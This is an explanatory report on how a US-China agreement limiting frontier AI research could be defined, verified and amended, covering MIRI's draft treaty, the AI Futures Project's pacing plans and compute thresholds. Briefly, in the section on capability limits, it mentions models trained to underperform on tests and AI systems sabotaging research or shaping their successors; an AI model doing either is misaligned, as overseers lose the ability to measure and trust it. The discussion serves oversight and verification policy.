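# Verification and consultation in arms-control agreements on AI research

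## What an agreement on AI research would limit, and why it would need checking

An arms-control agreement on AI research would commit states to limit the work that makes AI systems more capable. No such agreement is in force. Several groups have drafted one or worked out parts of one, usually with the United States and China at the centre, because most frontier AI development happens in those two countries. Each state that joined (a "party") would want verification, a way to gain justified confidence that the others are keeping the rules. It would also want consultation, an agreed way to raise a suspicion and get an answer before acting on it.

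Much of this work starts from the fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. The most detailed draft agreement is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that a state could support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of powerful systems.

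### Computation, data and algorithms

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets or changes them. The developer gives the model examples or tasks, measures its errors, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

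The model's capability depends mainly on computation, data and algorithms. Computation is the easiest to count. More of it lets a developer train a bigger model on more examples. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Hardware capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can do 989 trillion half-precision operations a second. Data is what the model learns from, and it can learn more from better-chosen examples with the same amount of computation. Algorithms are the structure of the model and the procedure that adjusts it. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that give the same capability with less computation.

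These inputs can partly substitute for one another, which is a problem for an agreement that limits only chips. Suppose states capped every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP and enforced the cap perfectly, but researchers kept finding methods that halved the necessary computation every year (a rate invented for illustration). After ten years, the necessary computation would have fallen by a factor of 1,024, so a run at the cap would match a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP by the old methods, and nobody would have broken the rule. Scher (2026) concludes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt has to cover all three inputs, or advances in one will counteract the restrictions on another.

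Because researchers need chips for their experiments, a tight enough limit on chips would also stop some of the research, but apparently not all of it. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can do that much arithmetic in 35 hours at full speed, or in about three days at a more realistic half speed. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

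Other evidence suggests that small experiments are often not enough. Practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the value of several of the most consequential innovations changes with the scale of training. A researcher testing whether a method works at the frontier therefore needs many chips, which makes the researcher easier to detect. The studies Scher cites disagree about how much a chip shortage would slow research as a whole, and the answer is not publicly established. Chip limits would probably slow research a good deal without ending it. The more researchers can learn from small experiments, the more an agreement has to rely on rules about the research itself.

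Restricted research is any research that the agreement would limit. Some of it would be prohibited research, which no party may do or permit. The rest would be controlled research, which a laboratory may do if it declares the work and accepts monitoring.

### A halt, a slower pace, or a warning

The MIRI draft is the clearest example of a halt. Its parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and forbid anyone to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. They would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, but current, safe AI applications would stay in use. The draft includes research rules because small, unmonitored clusters could still produce innovations. About half of those in Barnett's sample could have been developed on eight H100-equivalents,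 half the limit. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. They concede that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets through inspections, and that the political will for it does not exist yet.

A second bargain would let development continue, but later or more slowly than the companies would choose. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI may advance, calls this pacing, which it defines as moderating when AIs above a given capability level come into existence in some jurisdiction. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out an international effort to do this as part of a wider policy package, with serious domestic regulation coming only after the international deal. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses starting with US regulation instead. One option is to make companies use at least 70% of their computing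 power to serve outside customers. Another is to make them wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research.

A slower pace is in some ways harder to inspect than a halt. Any frontier training run would violate a halt, so an inspector would only have to find one. To check a pacing rule, the inspector also has to find out how much computing power the run took, which models helped with it and what the company did with the rest of its chips. The group points out that even under its bluntest option, a temporary pause in which all computing power goes to outside customers, companies might generate data and save it for later training, and human researchers would go on making inference more efficient.

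Two further designs mainly concern how to check compliance. Whole-lab inspection would let inspectors examine all of a laboratory's work, not only its chips and largest training runs. Under Mark Daley's declared-run regime, developers would have to declare individual training runs, and inspectors would check each run against its declaration.

The most modest agreement is mutual warning, in which each side promises to tell the other about serious incidents but accepts no limits on its research. Both sides give up little, and the warnings could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But there is almost nothing to verify, since a government that receives no warning cannot tell whether no incident occurred or the other side failed to report one.

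An agreement to halt or slow AI research would need checking because a party that secretly continued could take the lead while the others held back. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about acting alone. It expects an American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from by training on their outputs, and weaker algorithms to steal. That is a reason to begin without a treaty, though the group still wants to move to international pacing as early as feasible.

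### Who might break the rules

The right way to check depends on who might be cheating, and Scher names three kinds of violator. The most alarming is a secret state project, similar to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Its staff would be very good at security, it might have hidden data centres, and the other parties might not know that it existed. Inspectors cannot audit sites they don't know about, so detection would depend on intelligence agencies and on insiders who are willing to talk. Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family, and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Past searches for covert weapons programmes offer some guidance, but AI research would leave less physical evidence, because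 chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips.

With a known company, an inspector knows where the laboratory is but has to find out what the people in it are doing. Scher's examples are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, which have skilled developers and generally obey the law. Under MIRI's draft they would have to stop frontier research but could keep serving their existing models, so they would still have legitimate reasons to employ engineers, write code and run chips. Telling permitted work from forbidden work requires access from the inside, such as full-time auditors (the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978) or software that screens the company's code for forbidden work. Such access could also expose trade secrets to outsiders, a risk that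 hardly arises with a project nobody has found.

Another possible violator is a rogue academic or small group, perhaps with an ideological motive and little money. Scher expects such people to make progress slowly, if at all, unless one of them finds a new paradigm. Ordinary criminal law, sting operations and regular monitoring of publications are more useful against them than auditors, who could not sensibly be stationed with each one. Monitoring publications helps because someone who breaks the rules on principle may post the results online. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties and the stigma around them would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The guess assumes that violators fear the police, so it has little bearing on secret projects ordered by a state.

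Checking compliance is easier while people do the research. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at the frontier in the tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview the ones who pose the most risk. AI companies are working to automate this work, and anyone with a copy of a capable model can make more copies. Small models that run on consumer hardware would be much harder to find than a human research team. However, close surveillance of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of people.

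A broad goal such as "no dangerous research" has to be turned into a claim that someone can test. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) address this step in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November by twelve authors, including Chinese and Western researchers. They sort the possible methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They hope that better verification would widen what the two governments can agree on.

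### The diplomatic position in December 2026

So far the two governments have gone no further than mutual warning. Their officials had held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, attributes this mainly to staffing: generalist diplomats and security officials ran the talks, without technical knowledge of frontier models or authority over them.

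Donald Trump's state visit to China on 13–15 May 2026 (Fudan University, 2026) revived the subject. Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, according to Asia Society, but Washington issued no parallel statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, lists aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths and does not mention AI.

In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. The AI Futures Project quotes the letter as asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make a slower pace possible, but the letter did not commit any government to one.

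The United States and China published their first matching texts on AI in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit closed, says that it ended without a formal AI agreement. By the next day, both governments had published lists of outcomes. The Chinese list, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua, includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a next exchange in November and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *Trump, Xi agree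 to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026) quotes an American fact sheet with nearly the same contents, except that the White House now writes "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence". The two lists are the firmest commitments of the year, but neither limits research.

Bessent gave a speech in New York on 10 November, before the next meeting. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September, according to the same article, that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to the same outlet's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

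Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear what they agreed about AI. In China's account, published the same day as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to communicate more about AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's own statement, not as a joint undertaking, and does not mention military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader understanding but did not define the guardrails, and it is weak evidence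 of a commitment by the two governments.

By 28 November, neither the US nor China had explained how their understanding on military AI would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even a firm version would govern only how armed forces use AI, so laboratories could still make it more capable. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

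## Deciding which research to ban

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI research, their negotiators would first have to define which research the agreement covered. This is harder than setting limits on missiles or chips, which inspectors can count. Nobody knows at the start of a research project how much it will improve AI, and a method invented for reading X-rays may also improve chatbots. Article VIII of the MIRI draft is the most detailed attempt at a definition.

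### What Article VIII restricts

Scher and colleagues tried to keep the restrictions narrow. Article VIII applies only to research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It has four categories:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI systems, if they would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation it takes;
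- methods for spreading training over many sites, if they would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, together with training methods designed to get around the agreement's limits on computation;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The two chip categories are included mainly to protect verification. Inspectors can keep track of AI chips largely because few companies can make them, and new manufacturing methods could increase that number. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a hidden data centre would be harder to notice.

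The draft defines twenty terms but not "general-purpose", "significantly" or "dramatically", though much depends on them. The chip categories have no such qualifiers, so even a chip design that is 1% more efficient might count, unless the article's opening condition about material progress excludes it. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues argue that the ban has to cover any work that might make AI cheaper to train or more capable, including better algorithms for inference, whereas the text covers only training methods. Negotiators would have to decide which scope to adopt.

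Under the draft agreement, a Research Controls division within the technical body would decide whether restricted research is controlled or prohibited. Each party would send a representative to the division and let it review the party's controlled research. But the draft has no test for choosing between the two classes, no starting list, and no default for projects the division has not yet classified. When the agreement took effect, a laboratory director might know that a project was restricted but not whether to register it or stop it. The division would answer researchers' questions and could redraw the boundaries later, so its rulings would mostly determine what is banned.

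The parties must not do prohibited research or help anyone else do it. Help includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, and supplying controlled tools or chips. The rule is this broad because AI work is easy to divide between countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and they want all three governments to be responsible. However, the rule covers only prohibited research. Nothing in Article VIII stops a laboratory from publishing the results of controlled research, which anyone in the world could then use.

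Research on narrow applications is exempt if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The draft encourages such work in areas such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. Another version of *Article VIII*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such exemption. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency, however small, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. This version is easier to apply because it has fewer qualifiers to dispute, but it covers far more research, apparently including a student's thesis on a rule-based chess program.

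### Four sample projects

The difficulties are easier to see with some invented projects. Suppose a university group develops a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and it gives the same capability with 20% less computation. A saving of 20% is hardly dramatic, so the text seems to leave the group free to continue, while the commentary would restrict the work. The trouble with the text is that small savings multiply. If ten groups each found a 20% saving and the savings combined fully, the necessary computation would fall to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of its original level. That is a ninefold cut, and no single group would have done anything dramatic. The group also learns the size of its saving only by running the experiments, and by then it has already done the research. (Each party would have to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries,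 which would help once the harm was half done.)

A model that finds tumours on medical images is the easiest of the four to permit, since diagnosis is one of the draft's own examples. The team could still lose the exemption if it invented a new model structure that also worked well on text. Research on a seemingly narrow application has produced a general advance before. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the structure behind today's large language models, in a paper on machine translation. The exemption depends partly on the researchers' aim and partly on what they find, which they can't control.

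Low-bandwidth distributed training lets developers train one model on many small clusters joined by ordinary internet connections. Article VIII clearly covers it if it works at a large enough scale, and the division would only have to choose between controlling and prohibiting it. But suppose the developers are hospitals that want to train a shared diagnostic model without pooling their patients' records. Their work would meet the condition for the exemption because it would not advance general capabilities, but it would also give a violator a way to train outside monitored facilities. The draft does not specify which provision takes precedence. The drafters could fix this by withholding the exemption from any research that would undermine verification.

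The last project is a safety method that also raises capability. Suppose researchers train a model to find errors in its own reasoning so that people can supervise it more easily, and the model also becomes much better at mathematics and programming. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, so a significant gain in capability would make the method restricted. Classifying it as controlled research seems sensible, but the draft has no guidance on how to weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. This gap is probably the most serious, because Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt only after researchers have had years of success in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A ban that covered too much alignment research would prolong the halt.

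The AI Futures Project thinks that most research will probably mix safety and capability, and that regulators would struggle to separate them because the companies know more. Its proposal for American regulation largely avoids the need to separate them. Each company would have to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and publish the code and results with a few approved exceptions. A company that used this share to improve capability would fund the work alone, while its competitors could use the results. The proposal suits a slowdown, where some progress is acceptable, but not a halt, because publication would spread the methods that the parties were trying to suppress.

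### Other ways to draw the line

Article VIII sorts research mainly by topic. This has the advantage that researchers usually know their topic before they begin, but they can also move to one that the list omits. Scher and colleagues worry that banning only machine learning would encourage people to develop new kinds of AI outside the definition. They therefore leave room to restrict other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if those seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

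The parties could instead limit measured capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer this for training runs, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The AI Futures Project suggests testing models after training with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and keeping some of the tests private so that companies cannot prepare for them. A company might train its models to underperform on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the relevant tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of it. Testing after training makes sense for regulators who want to adjust the pace, but it is less useful to someone who thinks even one dangerous model would be unacceptable. A capability score would also miss the new optimiser, which achieves the same score with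 less computation, unless regulators also recorded the computation used.

Another option is to limit how far AI systems do the research themselves. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would let human researchers study any topic, but without help from the newest models. Finding the new optimiser would break the rule only if a group used a new model to find it. The government could also cap the capability of the models that may help, or forbid the use of AI in AI research altogether. The AI Futures Project argues that the nine-month rule has its largest effect where AI would otherwise advance fastest, and that it delays the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape their successors to suit themselves. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and the Project thinks they could learn to do this.

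The MIRI draft does not use this criterion. Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid controls on inference, which would be more invasive, and in August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up research substantially. That judgement will soon be out of date, and they also warn that if the world waited until AI could substantially automate its own development, an agreement would need controls on both inference and training.

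An approved list bans techniques by default. Under the MIRI draft, training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an AI Technique Whitelist kept by the technical body. A developer could not use the new optimiser in a large run until the technical body had listed it, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous or dramatic. Useful and harmless techniques would have to wait as well. The list restricts the use of techniques but not their discovery, so researchers could develop the optimiser in small experiments and publish it, and a violator could then use it in secret. The list therefore works best alongside a ban by topic, as in the draft.

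### What "AI 2040: Plan A" would allow

The AI Futures Project would permit much more research than MIRI would. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) reported the view behind the scenario, that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

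Companies could therefore continue to run experiments and train new models, but only in special data centres that both governments monitor. A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, recommends "total research transparency", under which nearly all code, algorithms and experimental results would become public, while the parameters of trained models would stay secret. Members of the public could buy computing time in the same centres and test unfinished models. The aim is for companies to put less effort into finding better algorithms because they would have to share them immediately with competitors.

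Both governments would limit how fast companies improve their algorithms. Regulators would also decide whether to allow individual algorithms, such as a new model structure that learns from fewer examples but is easier to understand. They would judge whether each line of safety research, including the safety method among the sample projects, is worth the capability it brings. Computing power would still grow. *Additional research for Plan A* argues that adding chips is the safer way to make progress because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

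The Plan A scenario also includes a ban of about six months on computation-heavy AI research in 2029. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's summary, describes a nearly total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities around 2035.

In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from small amounts of data while people use it. The method would be worth a great deal of money, but existing safety assessments depend on studying a model before its release and would no longer be valid if it could pick up new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators want to allow the method and American regulators want to ban it. After the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. More generally, a method is banned everywhere once most nations consider it unsafe, with each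 nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this is not a decision procedure. Agreements between states are normally supposed to limit brute bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system does. Plan A would give each government the power to cripple the other's AI industry, and the reviewer expects governments to refuse this unless they know how they would settle lesser disagreements. Members of the Plan A team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. They also argued that open research with case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than the present situation. They may be right, but the reviewer has identified a real gap in the plan, because two governments that already trusted each other to bargain well over continual learning would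 have less need of an agreement.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to restrict publication. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter called for restrictions on publishing and teaching advanced learning algorithms, with security clearances for researchers allowed to know about them. The commenter argued that most progress in AI has come from people giving their discoveries away, as Google did with the transformer. The Plan A team answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and that restricting speech is usually bad, but said it was open to the idea if there were political will and a way to reduce the harm. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could use it in secret. This is a strong argument against relying on secrecy, which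 might keep a dangerous method from small groups but not from the two states that the agreement most needs to restrain.

### How the parties would adopt and change a ban

The MIRI draft assigns disputes over which research to ban to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. To amend the agreement, the members send the proposal and their reasons to all parties, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus. The other parties can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

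Smaller changes are supposed to be quicker. Article VIII lets the technical body change the categories of restricted research by the process in Article III. However, Article III's list of articles open to ordinary technical changes omits Article VIII. A similar list in Article XIV also omits it, though the words "such as" suggest that list is only illustrative. The omission is probably a mistake, since Scher and colleagues write in their notes that changes to categories should be easy and rapid. It would still matter in a dispute, because a technical change may stand unless one Council member vetoes it, while an amendment needs both members to agree.

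There is also an emergency procedure, which does cover research. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change the boundaries of restricted research at once. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. For example, the Director-General could ban further work on a surprising breakthrough the day a laboratory reports it, but the research would become legal again after thirty days if either Washington or Beijing refused its approval. The draft leaves it unclear whether a member could veto the change within the thirty days, or whether the Director-General could reissue the same ban. Negotiators would need to settle this, because repeated bans could make a temporary power permanent.

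A consensus rule makes existing rules hard to change. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because nobody can weaken the agreement under short-term pressure, but one member can also prevent the other from strengthening it. In the dispute over continual learning, where the United States favours a ban and China opposes it, a deadlock under Article VIII would leave the method legal once any emergency ban lapsed, unless the existing categories already covered it. Under the approved list, the same deadlock would keep the method out of every training run above 10²² FLOP, because the United States could veto its addition. Parties that fear a surprise more than lost progress should therefore rely more on the approved list. However, either government could then block a harmless technique, perhaps because the other country's companies would profit from it.

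Older treaties have ways to stop a single country from blocking a decision. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the schedule for chemicals already on its list. If they try and fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the change, provided that it has a majority among the developing countries and a majority among the rest. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

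The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes. A change recommended by its Executive Council is approved unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus, so one objector can delay a change but not block it. The parties used this procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the lists of controlled chemicals. Scher and colleagues suggest that their agreement could adopt similar language, though they do not draft it.

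In the continual-learning dispute, the Montreal rule could impose the ban on China if enough other countries supported it and the parties treated the ban as a tightening of an existing restriction. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule could do the same after a delay, if the parties accepted that the change was merely technical. China would surely contest both classifications. Neither rule would work in a council of two, because a two-thirds majority would require both members. The parties would have to give votes to more countries, and the reviewer of Plan A doubts that either great power would let others break a tie. A possible compromise would borrow Montreal's double majority and put the United States and China in different groups of countries, so that neither could block a ban without support from its own group. They might accept that more readily than a simple vote, but neither seems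 likely to propose it.

### Objections and precedents

Scher and colleagues answer the objection that a research ban would forgo useful AI by saying that people could still develop narrow applications. They think research rules are necessary because steady progress could eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, a sudden advance like the transformer could come with little warning, and a new kind of AI might need very few chips. They hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI, though they admit that it may have to be fairly broad within it. The chip rules make that hope doubtful because hospitals and climate scientists use AI chips too, and it is unclear whether the exemption for narrow applications would give them more efficient chips.

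Defenders of free inquiry object to the principle of banning research as well as to the cost. Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea, but they point to several precedents. One is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The agreement is evidence that scientists will sometimes restrain themselves when they face a new danger. But the biologists were restricting particular experiments for safety, not trying to stop a whole field from advancing, and companies' futures did not yet depend on the work.

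The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a closer match for Article VIII. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials was secret by default until a government commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. The rule applies even to information that private researchers discover for themselves. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration makes the everyday decisions about what the rule covers, and the Research Controls division would do the same for AI. But Article VIII lacks the Act's clear default, so a new AI method would not be secret or prohibited from the moment of its discovery. Governments also controlled most nuclear research from the start, whereas the know-how for AI is already spread across the private sector, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

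The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret doctrine violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but similar information appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case as moot. A ban on publishing or teaching AI research would raise the same question, even if a treaty required the ban, because a treaty cannot override the US Constitution. The government would probably find it harder to defend secrecy for a general machine-learning method, which has many peaceful uses, than for the design of a bomb.

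Other American laws allow narrower restrictions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions, and it has issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. Until 1996 it also controlled cryptographic techniques as munitions. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with the funding and publication of AI research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Withdrawing public money is legally much simpler than forbidding publication, but private companies fund most frontier research. Scher and colleagues add that the precedents show only that such measures are feasible, not that they would work for AI.

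Scher and colleagues concede that governments could also abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. As safeguards, they propose international control, narrow powers and openness about how governments use those powers. The comparison has some force, but only for readers who think superintelligence is likely soon. The vague wording of Article VIII also weakens the safeguards, because an official who can decide what "significantly" means can shut down one laboratory and spare another.

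The AI Futures Project has the same problem with its own proposals. Its best guess at an ideal system for American regulation caps the risk that each company may create, as estimated by outside assessors. The group concedes that such a cap is more open to government malice than limits on computing power, which apply to all companies equally and make corruption easier to catch. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* defends the plan against the charge of central planning by pointing to its tradable permits, but concedes that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to run as a market. For those limits, the group relies on openness. *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that if the research is public, courts and outsiders can see whether a regulator is punishing a company for political reasons or responding to a real danger. That protection would be much weaker under the MIRI draft, because the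 parties could not publish prohibited research to show that they were right to prohibit it.

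## Setting the numerical thresholds

Article VIII depends heavily on how an official interprets words such as "significantly". Numerical limits leave less room for dispute because an inspector inside a data centre can count chips and arithmetic operations. The MIRI draft has four such limits, and Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as best guesses that need more study. The harder problem is that as algorithms improve, developers can build more capable systems within the same limits.

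### The four limits in the MIRI draft

The best-known limit is 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model. Scher and colleagues chose it because it was slightly below the computation used to train models that were near the frontier in August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴). It was also below the level at which they expected danger with the algorithms of the time, which left room for algorithms to improve. The technical body could authorise larger runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses that it considered safe.

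Earlier treaties have also set caps below what already existed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The MIRI draft is milder, since existing models above the cap would stay in use. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 such models, and developers had published the parameters of many. No government can recall published parameters, but large improvements to these models take many chips, so governments can try to prevent them. The draft therefore bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates the agreement.

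Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Models of that size had so far seemed innocuous, and a hobbyist is unlikely to train one by accident. Monitoring these runs would also help the technical body notice forbidden research, because models trained with the same amount of computation should not keep getting much better if that research has stopped.

The last limit is on hardware. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or have links totalling more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centres with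 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They consider even a limit of 16 challenging to enforce, but accept that the technical body might have to lower it to 8.

### How the limits fit together

The hardware limit is meant to make the training limits hard to break in secret. Sixteen H100s perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ half-precision operations per second. At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Real training runs never keep their chips fully busy, and at 40% of full speed the same run takes 18 days.

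| Size of training run | Sixteen H100s at full speed | At 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit on further training of old models) | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit on new models) | 2 years | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of full speed. An H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as half-precision ones, and the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so the two calculations agree.

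The limits fit together well for new models. Few people would run half a million dollars' worth of chips for five years to train a model that was already behind the frontier in 2025. The limit on old models is weaker, because someone with the same sixteen chips could train a powerful published model past the 10²³ limit in about six months. The draft also seems to have a loophole, because neither its definition of a training run nor its article on training specifies whether inspectors should add up consecutive runs on the same model. If they should not, a developer could train an old model in any number of runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each without having to report them. The drafters could close the loophole by counting all the computation that anyone has used on a model since the agreement began.

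A violator could also join several small clusters. Ten of them would cut the training time from five years to six months if the slow links between them caused no delay. The draft would treat the ten as one illegal cluster because they work on the same task, but inspectors would have to find them first. To make this kind of training harder, the draft also caps an unmonitored cluster's memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in sixteen H100s.

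### How a fixed limit loosens

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the best legal model from becoming more capable over three years, the parties would have to divide the limit by 3³, or 27, lowering it from 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, gives a newer estimate of about sixfold a year. At that rate, the parties would have to divide the limit by 216, lowering it to 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the threshold where monitoring begins. If they left the thresholds unchanged, a developer could after three years legally train a model as capable as the best one allowed at the start, without telling anyone.

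The hardware limit also loosens over time. After three years, sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed could match the original five-year run in 68 days at the threefold rate, or in eight and a half days at the sixfold rate. To keep that run at five years, the parties would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.6 at the threefold rate, or to 0.07 at the sixfold rate, which is less computing power than a good gaming computer has. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

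A yearly average also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite the 2024 study's estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

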